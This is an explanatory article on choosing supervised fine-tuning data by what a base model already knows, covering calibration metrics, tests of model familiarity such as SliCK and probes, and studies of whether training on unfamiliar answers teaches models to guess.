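# Selecting supervised training data by model familiarity to preserve calibration

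## Calibration, supervised fine-tuning and familiar data

Selecting supervised training data by model familiarity means choosing, editing or weighting a language model's training examples according to which facts the model can already supply. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it to imitate example answers, some of which contain facts it never learned. Selecting the data by familiarity is meant to preserve calibration, so that the model's high-confidence answers are mostly right and its guesses carry low confidence. Researchers disagree about which examples harm calibration, and many of their experiments measured only a proxy for confidence.

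### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of documents and gradually adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, since it may follow a question with more questions of the same kind.

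Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the next step. The developer pairs prompts with answers, called targets, and trains the base model to reproduce each target when given its prompt. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which a scoring rule grades the model's own answers. "Post-training" covers both stages. Some studies compare models before and after all of post-training, so they cannot isolate the effect of SFT.

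SFT uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a target of T tokens y₁ … y_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to one target token, its negative log-likelihood (NLL). The NLL is 0.11 for a token at probability 0.9 and 4.6 for a token at 0.01. Suppose a target states that a minor painter was born in 1874, and the base model, whose pretraining documents never mentioned her, spreads its probability over the years of the nineteenth century. The NLL of the year is then large, and the update raises the probability of "1874" after that prompt. No term in the loss measures whether the date is true or whether pretraining gave the model any grounds for it. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) studies the mismatch between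 what targets require and what the base model has reliably learned as a source of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

In expectation, the SFT loss, NLL, reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, a standard result that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recall in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. If a prompt appeared 100 times and 70 of its answers agreed, the best probability for that answer would be 0.7. But SFT datasets tend to have one answer per prompt, developers may train on them for several passes, and the loss on that one answer keeps falling until its probability reaches 1. Guo and colleagues saw a similar effect in image classifiers. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. In one 110-layer network, error on unseen images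 fell from 29% to 27% while NLL on those images got worse.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are right. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Checking this takes two inputs per answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*: a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

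ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Take a model that answers 100 questions, half of them at confidence 0.9 and half at 0.6.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.10, all of it from overconfidence in the upper group. Readers cannot tell this from the ECE alone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes that ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so one value can mix over- and underconfidence.

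ECE also depends on how answers are grouped into bins. If 40 of the 50 answers at 0.6 in the example were right, the model would be overconfident by 0.20 in the 0.9 group and underconfident by 0.20 in the 0.6 group, giving an ECE of 0.20. With all hundred answers in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, so ECE would be 0. Using more bins can leave too few predictions in each. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example with nine predictions, where going from five bins to ten leaves half of the bins empty and others with a single prediction. Differences of a point or so in ECE between two training recipes therefore deserve little weight unless the studies used the same bins and plenty of questions.

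The Brier score and AUROC often appear alongside ECE. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures only ranking, so subtracting 0.2 from every confidence changes calibration but not AUROC. In practice, calibration can improve while ranking gets worse. In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered ECE because accuracy rose. However, AUROC fell to 0.785, meaning the model's confidence had become a poorer guide to which answers were wrong.

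### Three quantities that studies call confidence

Token probability comes straight from the model's output. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the chosen option. A free-form answer has many tokens, so their probabilities have to be combined. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages them, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe multiplying them and taking the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, to correct for length. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer have probability 0.95 and the tenth, a year, has 0.10, the average is about 0.87 and the length-corrected product about 0.76, although the year is the one token that carries the fact and is close to a blind guess. A variant called P(True) shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "true".

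In its simplest form, measuring a model's confidence by agreement among repeated samples does not require access to its probabilities. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks how often the answers have the same meaning. If the question is where someone was born, naming the same town every time counts as high confidence and naming many different towns counts as low confidence. This measure is misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time.

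A model can also express its certainty in words when asked, as a percentage or a phrase such as "very high". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users see only the text, so they rely on this stated certainty, but it is sensitive to how the researcher phrases the request.

Token probability, stated confidence and agreement among samples can differ widely in calibration on the same model. Tan and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two sets of factual questions. On TriviaQA, average token probability and stated confidence both had an ECE of about 0.17 to 0.18, against 0.24 for sample agreement. On Natural Questions, stated confidence did much better (0.27) than token probability (0.45) or agreement (0.49). Fine-tuning can also move these measures in opposite directions. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), which followed six models through SFT on translation, question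 answering and mathematics, reports that a score from token probabilities tended to rise on outputs whose quality had fallen, while a score from sample agreement tended to fall on outputs that had improved. A result for one measure should therefore be tested before it is applied to another.

### Accuracy, factual precision and abstention

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Factual precision is the share of true claims in a longer text, such as a short biography. Neither takes the model's confidence into account. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" with confidence 0.7, on a set where seven in ten pictures show cats, has an ECE of zero but cannot tell cats from dogs.

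Abstention, or declining to answer, is harder to separate from calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reasonably count refusals and hedges as behavioural signals of confidence, but a refusal is a yes-or-no act that gives no probability to check. Refusals also change ECE by changing which answers are scored. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all at confidence 0.9, and gets 60 right, for an ECE of 0.30. Training then makes it refuse 20 of the questions without changing its confidence in the other answers. If it would have got all 20 wrong, it is now right on 60 of 80 and its ECE falls to 0.15. If it would have got all 20 right, it is now right on 40 of 80 and its ECE rises to 0.40.

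A single round of SFT can improve accuracy while worsening calibration. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on the general instruction set OpenHermes and tested it on multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, but ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, the model's average confidence was near 0.69. With label smoothing, which changes the training target to leave a little probability for every other option, accuracy was almost the same (37.0%) and ECE was only 0.044. The increase in ECE was much smaller for Mistral 7B, which went from 0.041 to 0.053 on the same data without smoothing.

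Post-training as a whole can also improve accuracy while worsening calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. All six became more accurate but worse calibrated by token probability. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 62.8% to 69.1%, and its ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.167. This increase can't be attributed to SFT alone, because post-training also included reinforcement learning. Part of it also comes from the chat format, since the post-trained model's ECE was 0.118 without it.

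SFT does not always harm calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) describes models whose high confidence did not indicate correctness before training, and reports that SFT cut their ECE to around 7% on a commonsense quiz and about 4% on a content-moderation task. The targets were single decisions, with no chain of facts to recall, so the result may not extend to factual answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* measured how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, and found that SFT worsened this ranking in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score and improved it in 104. Although this property is closer to AUROC than to ECE, the near-even split is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that fine-tuning makes confidence less reliable.

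Calibration is measured directly less often than it should be. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, though they present the check as an illustration and not a full survey. Research on training data has a similar gap. For instance, the main results of Becker and colleagues concern factual errors and refusals rather than calibration.

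### Which examples should a developer train on?

If SFT sometimes worsens calibration and sometimes improves it, the content of the training examples is a likely cause. An example is familiar if the base model can already supply its facts, and unfamiliar otherwise, as judged by a stated test such as asking the model the question several times before training. The developer's question is which examples to train on, given the facts the base model can already supply.

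Some researchers would leave unfamiliar examples out because they think a model trained to state facts it doesn't know learns to guess. Becker and colleagues study a less drastic version, which keeps the prompt and rewrites the target so that it contains only claims the base model can recall. Others would keep the unfamiliar question and change the answer to an admission of uncertainty. Another proposal keeps the whole example but reduces or removes the loss on tokens that the base model finds improbable. Some researchers would take new facts out of SFT altogether and supply them through further pretraining on documents or through retrieval when a user asks. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) gives this view some support, since a fine-tuned model in that study recalled none of the newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

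Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, instead attribute miscalibration to the familiar examples. As these took up a larger share of the training set, ECE got worse, because accuracy soon levelled off while token-probability confidence kept rising. If they are right, a developer who removes unfamiliar facts to reduce hallucination could make the model more overconfident.

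## How to estimate what a base model already knows

Developers who want to drop unfamiliar examples, or who share Wang and colleagues' worry about familiar ones, first have to determine which examples the base model already knows. Nobody can read a list of facts out of a model's parameters, so researchers mostly either ask the base model the question and check its answers, or show it the target answer and record the probability the model assigns to it. These tests differ greatly in how much compute they need, and they can all miss facts that a model stores but fails to produce.

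### Asking the question many times

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues introduced a test called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They applied it to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, using short factual questions that the model had to answer from memory.

To get a base model to answer questions, the researchers began each prompt with four solved examples of the same kind. To test whether the model can give Ron Konopka's occupation (geneticist), the prompt lists four other people with their occupations, then asks for his. The choice of examples affects the answer, so the researchers drew ten random sets of four. With each set, the model produced one greedy answer, taking the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers at temperature 0.5, which allows some less probable tokens. This gave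 170 answers per question. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda; the model also answered Belmopan) |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist; greedy answers included actor) |
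| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County; the model named several US states) |

About a quarter of the 81,700 training questions were HighlyKnown and about a third were Unknown. The shares varied widely by question type. Only 5% of questions asking which country a place is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those asking where a person was born.

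There is no true list of a model's knowledge to check such labels against, so Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the model still got Unknown facts wrong after fine-tuning on other facts, as it should if the labels are right. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on five different mixtures of examples and scored each resulting model on test questions from every category. When they stopped training at the best point, accuracy was 95% to 99% on HighlyKnown questions, 53% to 70% on MaybeKnown, 6% to 14% on WeaklyKnown and under 2% on Unknown. Even after 50 passes over the training data, accuracy on Unknown questions never rose above 3.2%. They concluded that SliCK wrongly labels a fact Unknown in at most about 3% of cases. The test measured only accuracy, not the model's confidence.

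Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with P(True), which earlier work had used to have models grade their own answers. They instead gave the model the reference answer and called the fact unknown if P(True) fell below a threshold. They tried every threshold and compared the two methods where both labelled the same share of questions unknown. The fine-tuned model answered many more of the questions P(True) had marked unknown than of those SliCK had marked unknown, so P(True) was the worse guide to what the model could produce. SliCK got worse with fewer than ten sets of examples. The researchers call the comparison preliminary, and it covers one model.

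This accuracy takes a lot of compute. Labelling the full dataset took more than 15 million generated answers, each only a few words long. Long answers would take more compute and need a different check, because a biography can't match a reference word for word and may mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. Methods that edit such answers test each claim separately.

### Fewer samples, or none

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, used a lighter version of the same idea on Llama 2 7B, an open base model. For trivia questions, they showed the model a few solved examples, sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones. An example counts as unfamiliar if this score, which ranges from 0 to 12, is above a chosen threshold. The score also let them sort test questions by unfamiliarity more finely than SliCK, which has only four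 categories.

For multiple-choice questions, they used the NLL of the correct option, which takes a single pass through the model and requires no generated answers. With four options, a model that has no idea gives each a probability of 0.25, for an NLL of 1.39. The NLL falls to 0.36 if the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7, and rises to 3.0 if it gives it 0.05. Values well above 1.39 therefore indicate that the model favours a wrong option. A threshold on the NLL treats both ignorance and a firm mistake as unfamiliar, although a developer might want to handle them differently.

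Wang and colleagues wanted a test that could run during training, when repeated sampling would be too slow. The SFT loss is already a negative log-likelihood (NLL), so they labelled an example familiar if its NLL fell below a threshold. To set the threshold, they had the model answer a sample of 80 to 1,000 training questions, then recorded whether each answer was correct and the NLL of the target answer. They tried a grid of thresholds and kept the one that maximized the sum of the share of correctly answered questions below the threshold and the share of incorrectly answered questions above it. They repeated this as training went on, for instance after every pass over the data.

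Adding the two rates matters because models often get most of the sample right, so a threshold chosen for overall accuracy can do well even if it mislabels the few unfamiliar examples. When Wang and colleagues chose the threshold by overall accuracy on three multiple-choice datasets, the share of unfamiliar examples it mislabelled rose from under 1% to between 3% and 5%.

Their NLL labels agreed with right-or-wrong labels in the style of SliCK about 99% of the time on five multiple-choice datasets, and about 84% of the time on two sets of open questions. The 99% is weaker evidence than it looks because three of the five datasets have two options per question. With two options, the model's preferred answer is right exactly when the right option has a probability above one half, which is an NLL below 0.69, so a threshold near that value is almost by definition the same test. Open questions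 are a better test of the method. On those, it labelled about one in five familiar examples as unfamiliar, and about one in ten unfamiliar examples as familiar.

Much of the difficulty with open questions comes from wording. A target can have a high NLL because the fact is new to the model or because the model would have phrased the answer differently. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the model briefly on the task before setting the first threshold, so that it learned the expected style. This raised the AUROC of the NLL as a detector of familiar examples from 0.73 to 0.89 on one set of open questions and from 0.71 to 0.91 on the other. Selection scores based on perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token, have the same problem.

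The 84% agreement is limited evidence about base models for two reasons. Wang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and averaged agreement over the whole of training, during which a model may have learned some targets that it could not supply at the start. They also counted only HighlyKnown examples as familiar when they studied how familiarity affects calibration. If they did the same when measuring agreement, they left out the MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown examples, which are the hardest to classify.

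### Errors from sampling

A sampling test can miss a fact by chance. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 1% of its samples. The chance that 160 independent samples are all wrong is 0.99^160, or about 20%. In that case, SliCK labels the fact Unknown unless a greedy answer is right. The table gives the same chance for other recall rates and sample sizes.

| Share of samples with the right answer | Missed by 12 samples | Missed by 160 samples | Missed by 1,000 samples |
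|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 85% | 37% |
| 1% | 89% | 20% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 54% | 0.03% | practically never |
| 10% | 28% | practically never | practically never |

Real tests do somewhat worse than this, since SliCK draws its samples in groups of 16 that share a prompt, and one misleading prompt may spoil the whole group. Sampling at temperature 0.5 also matters, because it squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If an answer depends on a single token, and the right token has a probability of 1% while one wrong token has the other 99%, squaring reduces the right token's share to about 0.01%, and 160 samples will miss it 98% of the time. If the 99% is instead split evenly among 99 wrong tokens, squaring changes nothing and the chance of missing the right token stays at 20%. SliCK is thus most likely to miss a fact when the model strongly favors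 one wrong answer.

Lucky guesses can also make SliCK count a fact as known when the model doesn't know it. Suppose a question asks which US state a town is in, and the model guesses evenly among the fifty. Each sample has a 2% chance of being right, so there is a 96% chance that at least one of 160 is right and SliCK counts the fact as known. Of the questions about a performer's type of music, only 3% were HighlyKnown but 45% were MaybeKnown, as one would expect if the model often guessed a common genre. Patchy knowledge could produce the same pattern, and the labels can't distinguish it from guessing. The 3% error estimate covers only facts labelled Unknown, so it doesn't measure how often guesses are counted as knowledge.

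Exact matching adds a smaller error. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed to match the reference and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were right but more or less specific than the reference. Some facts may therefore have been placed in too low a category, although a fact is classed as Unknown only if all 170 answers fail to match.

### Is the fact missing or only hard to recall?

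Even a test with unlimited samples would measure only what a model can produce, and two studies suggest that models store more than that. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge by ranking. They collected many candidate answers to a question, scored each one, and paired every right answer with every wrong one. Their measure is the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher, so a value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one. Their definition allows any scoring method, so they could compare the knowledge shown in a model's output with the knowledge in its internal state. They scored the output by the probability of the answer, with and without a correction for length, and by P(True). They scored the internal state with a probe, a linear classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the numbers the model computes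 while reading the question and answer. They trained the probe on questions separate from the test questions.

The experiment used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 hard-to-guess questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, sampled at temperature 1. For every model and question type, the probe ranked answers better than any score taken from the output. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best of the output scores throughout.

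In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. The researchers then added the reference answer to the list by hand. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. That is about one in six of the questions that would be classified as unknown after 1,000 samples. A few of these may be luck. A probe that ranked at random would also put the right answer first one time in six if there were only five wrong candidates, though most of these questions probably had more. The share was 7.2% of questions when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

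This estimate of one in six is compatible with the much lower 3% that Gekhman and colleagues (2024) gave for SliCK, because the 3% counts facts that a fine-tuned model can state, while the one in six counts facts that a probe can pick out when the answer is already on the list. The same difference may help explain why P(True) did poorly against SliCK. That comparison judged both tests by what the model could produce after training, which favours a test that asks the model to produce answers. A test that asks whether a given answer is true may also register facts that the model can only recognise. P(True) still makes mistakes. In *Inside-Out*, when Gemma was asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine, P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group".

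In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately using only the model's outputs, so they could include commercial systems. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence in one task and answer a direct question in the other. A fact counted as stored if most of the eight sampled answers were right on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the surrounding text, two in the direction of the article (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig there?). A fact counted as recalled if most samples were right on each of the four questions.

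The strongest of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, they failed to recall only 11% or 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most a fifth of the facts they had not stored. This difference supports the view that the storage test detects real knowledge, since reasoning should help much more with facts a model has stored.

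Part of the gap between storage and recall follows from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model that can name the venue from the band but not the band from the venue therefore has a recall failure, even though most people would say that it knows where the gig took place. This recall rule is also much stricter than SliCK's, which keeps a fact out of Unknown if even one of 170 answers is right, so many of the facts that GPT-5 failed to recall would be MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown under SliCK. This means that "a quarter to a third" is not the rate at which SliCK mislabels stored facts.

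Why a model fails to answer also depends on its size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. A small model that fails to answer has therefore usually not stored the fact, while the largest models have usually stored it but fail to recall it. Much of the research on familiarity in fine-tuning uses models of seven to nine billion parameters, where both causes are likely to be common.

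Neither study settles how to estimate what a base model knows. *Inside-Out* used instruction-tuned models, and Calderon and colleagues mostly tested post-trained models, noting that post-training may itself make stored facts harder to reach. Their storage test would still suit a base model well, because pretraining teaches a model to continue documents. For each fact, a developer would need a document that contains it, with wording close to what the model saw in pretraining.

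### What wrong labels do to a filtered dataset

Suppose a developer labels 10,000 examples with SliCK and deletes the 3,400 labeled Unknown. If 3% of those labels are wrong, the developer loses about 100 usable examples, which hardly matters. If the model has stored one in six of the deleted facts, the developer loses about 570 examples that might have taught it to retrieve what it has stored. None of these studies compared a model fine-tuned on stored facts that it could not recall with one fine-tuned on facts that it had never stored, so it remains open whether the two kinds of facts do the same harm.

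A filter based on recall removes obscure subjects and questions asked in an unusual direction more often than storage alone would justify. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones, but it directly recalled 85% of the stored popular facts and only 63% of the stored obscure ones. Reverse questions were also harder.

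Filtering changes the mixture of questions even when every label is right. In the training set used by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), questions about which country a place is in and questions about where a person was born each make up just under 10% of the examples. Removing the Unknown examples would raise the share of country questions to 14% and lower the share of birthplace questions to 7%. The researchers kept the proportions fixed in their experiments to avoid this effect. A developer who filters without doing so may mistake the effect of a changed mixture for an effect of familiarity.

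Lucky guesses cause the opposite problem by leaving unsupported facts in the filtered data. A stricter rule, such as keeping only HighlyKnown examples, removes most of these unsupported facts but also discards many facts that the model can sometimes supply.

The harm from a wrong label depends on how the developer uses it. Mistakenly deleting an example whose fact the model already stores wastes only that example. Replacing its answer with "I don't know" is worse, because it trains the model to refuse a question it might have learned to answer. Some researchers use tests on hidden states to choose which examples to relabel this way. Wang and colleagues found a different harm. They penalize high confidence on examples that their test labels familiar, and accuracy on other tasks fell when they applied such penalties to unfamiliar examples.

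## Why copying unfamiliar answers may teach a model to guess

A common reason to sort training examples by familiarity is the worry that copying answers with unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess. Leo Gao gave an early version of this argument in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021). OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave another in a 2023 talk on truthfulness, reported by the news site The Decoder, and Goldberg explained Schulman's reasoning in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). The argument assumes that the targets contain facts the model lacks, that the model can still lower its loss by producing an answer of the right type when it can't produce the right answer, and that it carries this habit over to new questions it can't answer.

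### The argument from imitation

Behaviour cloning trains a system to make an expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. SFT is a case of it, with the writer of the targets as the expert. Gao is concerned about the difference in knowledge between expert and system. If the expert has excellent common sense and rarely needs to ask a clarifying question, a model that copies this behaviour will ask just as rarely, although it knows less and ought to ask more often.

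To imitate the expert, the model has to fill in whatever the expert knew and it does not. Gao expresses this with a standard identity:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h)

Here x is what the expert writes, h is information that the expert had and the model lacks, and the sum runs over all possible values of h. A model that matches P(x) perfectly behaves as if it drew h at random from its prior and then wrote what an expert who had seen that value would write.

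Suppose the base model gives a hundred birth years equal probability for the minor painter born in 1874. The writer of the target answer looked up the date and stated it without hedging. A model that imitates such writers as well as possible also states a year without hedging, but it picks each of the hundred with probability 0.01 and is wrong 99 times in 100. Gao stresses that the model gives no sign of this failure. If a developer tries to put everything the writer knew into the prompt but leaves out one item, the model makes that item up.

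In this example, the model's token probabilities are calibrated, since it gives its chosen year a probability of 0.01 and is right 1% of the time. But its wording is badly calibrated, because stating a date without hedging expresses near-certainty. Gao's argument therefore predicts overconfidence in the text that users read. By itself, it gives no reason to expect a higher ECE from token probabilities, which many researchers measure.

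Schulman described the base model as a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model a function that reads answers off the graph. If a training question asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to answer from what it has stored. If the question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and "Solo" is not in the graph, the model learns to give a title that it has not stored. The target is true in both cases, so checking targets for errors does not solve the problem.

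Developers can't easily avoid unfamiliar answers, because the people who write the training data don't know which facts the model has stored. Answers written by another model have the same problem. Schulman predicted that small models would hallucinate more if developers trained them on ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca recipe, because ChatGPT has stored more facts. Unfamiliar answers are easy to find in datasets of obscure facts, such as the one in which Gekhman and colleagues found that about a third of the questions were Unknown to their base model. It is less clear how common they are in general instruction data.

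Goldberg argues that when a model is trained on an answer it does not know, it may simply memorise that question and answer. He considers this harmless but not very useful, since the developer wants the model to answer questions outside the training data. If the model instead learns a general habit, it learns to make things up. He limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory, which excludes tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story. Goldberg says that the argument "provably holds", which seems too strong. The training data include both answers the model knows and answers it does not, and whether it learns from them to recall facts or to invent plausible ones is an empirical question.

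The converse problem arises when the model knows more than the writer. If a biographer writes "her date of birth is not known" and the base model has stored the date, that answer trains the model to withhold it. Gao describes the same effect in a system that gathers information, which learns to collect facts it doesn't need and then ignore them, so its decision is no better than the expert's. He thinks this is usually less dangerous, though it wastes effort and may lead developers to underestimate the system. Goldberg says models that learn from GPT's answers may learn to decline questions that they could answer but GPT could not. One dataset can cause both problems, making the model overconfident on subjects the writer knew better and underconfident on subjects the model knew better.

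### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues turned the argument into a prediction that they could test. For a familiar example, the base model already connects the question with its answer, so training has something to build on. For an unfamiliar one, this connection is largely missing. The model can still reduce its loss, however, by learning which answers tend to go with unfamiliar questions. If D is the set of unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target of example i and ℓ is the loss, the best single response to all of them is

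P_unf(y) = argmin over P of Σ ℓ(P(y), sᵢ), summed over the examples in D

Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns an intelligent "blind guess" during fine-tuning and falls back on it when it later gets an unfamiliar question. This guess is a probability distribution over answers that is the same for every question.

For SFT, the blind guess is simply the mix of targets in the unfamiliar examples. Suppose that answer k makes up a share f_k of these targets and that the model gives it probability P_k whatever the question. The average loss is

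−Σ f_k · ln P_k

which is smallest when every P_k equals f_k. The table works this out for three sets of unfamiliar targets, treating each answer as a single unit.

| Unfamiliar targets | Blind guess | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.25 on each letter | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Half B, half C | 0.5 on B and 0.5 on C | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Always "I don't know" | 1 on "I don't know" | 0 |

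If half the targets are B and half are C, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all four letters has a loss of 1.39. It can halve that loss by putting half its probability on B and half on C, without learning anything about the subject of the questions. Picking a letter at random with high confidence is much worse. If the four letters are equally common and the model puts 0.97 on one of them and 0.01 on each of the others, its average loss is about 3.46. So as long as the model can't tell which letter goes with which question, the loss pushes it towards a spread-out guess.

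The model can get below these values only by memorising which answer goes with which question. Gekhman and colleagues found that models fit unfamiliar examples more slowly than familiar ones, so the blind guess probably describes training best when training stops before the model has memorised much. Once a model has memorised its targets and gives each a probability near 1, the formula no longer determines how confident the model will be on new questions.

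The hypothesis is also idealised, because models usually know something about a question. Suppose that half of the unfamiliar questions ask for one of 50 equally common years and half for one of 50 equally common towns. A model that gave every question the same distribution of answers would have a loss of ln 100 (about 4.61) at best, and would sometimes answer "when" with a town. A model that can tell the two kinds of question apart can reach ln 50 (about 3.91). It should therefore learn to answer "when" with a year, which is the plausible wrong answer that Gao, Schulman and Goldberg had in mind. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions and that many real ones are partly familiar.

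### Changing the unfamiliar targets

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B by changing the targets of unfamiliar examples and comparing the resulting models. They evaluated each model on unseen questions from the same source as its training questions, and sorted these questions by how unfamiliar they were to the base model.

For multiple-choice questions, they used MMLU and set the NLL threshold at 0.36, a loose cut-off that labels a question unfamiliar even if the base model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6. Half of the training examples were familiar and half unfamiliar. In one version of the data, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D in both halves. In the other, the familiar half stayed the same, but the correct letters in the unfamiliar half were split evenly between B and C.

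Both models gave the correct letter a higher probability when the test question was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the model with evenly spread targets moved towards 25% on each letter, and the model with B and C targets moved towards 50% on each of those two. The even spread is weak evidence that the training targets caused the guesses, because a model that does not know the answer might spread its probability evenly without that training. The shift to B and C is much harder to explain otherwise, because the familiar targets did not favour those letters. A rival theory, that new facts interfere with stored ones, also gives no reason to expect B and C over A and D.

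Kang and colleagues measured average predicted probabilities and did not report ECE. An average of 25% per letter could come from a model that spreads its probability evenly on every question, or from one that is nearly certain of a different letter each time. Only the evenly spread model would be calibrated. If every prediction matched the blind guess exactly, a model trained on evenly spread targets would have a confidence of 0.25 and be right a quarter of the time. A model trained on B and C targets would have a confidence of 0.5 but still be right only a quarter of the time on a test where all four letters are equally common. In this idealised case, unfamiliar examples cause no miscalibration in token probabilities if their answers are representative of the answers to later questions.

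The experiment on TriviaQA is closer to the situation that Goldberg described. The threshold for an unfamiliar example was more than six wrong answers out of twelve. Kang and colleagues trained three models:

- one on the true answer to every question
- one on true answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones
- one with the same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned to questions at random.

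The model trained only on true answers was mostly right on familiar questions and gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The model trained to say "I don't know" only on unfamiliar questions was also mostly right on familiar ones, but it increasingly declined to answer unfamiliar ones. When the refusals were assigned at random, the model's responses did not vary with familiarity. The last two models were trained on equally many refusals, so the difference between them must come from which questions had refusals as answers. Llama 2 7B must also have had some usable signal of what it did not know in order to decline the right questions. The experiment measured the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, but did not directly measure calibration.

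Kang and colleagues attribute these results to the unfamiliar examples, on the grounds that nothing else differed between the models. That is true when comparing the model trained on true answers throughout with the one trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. The random assignment also changed the targets of some familiar examples, so that comparison is less clean.

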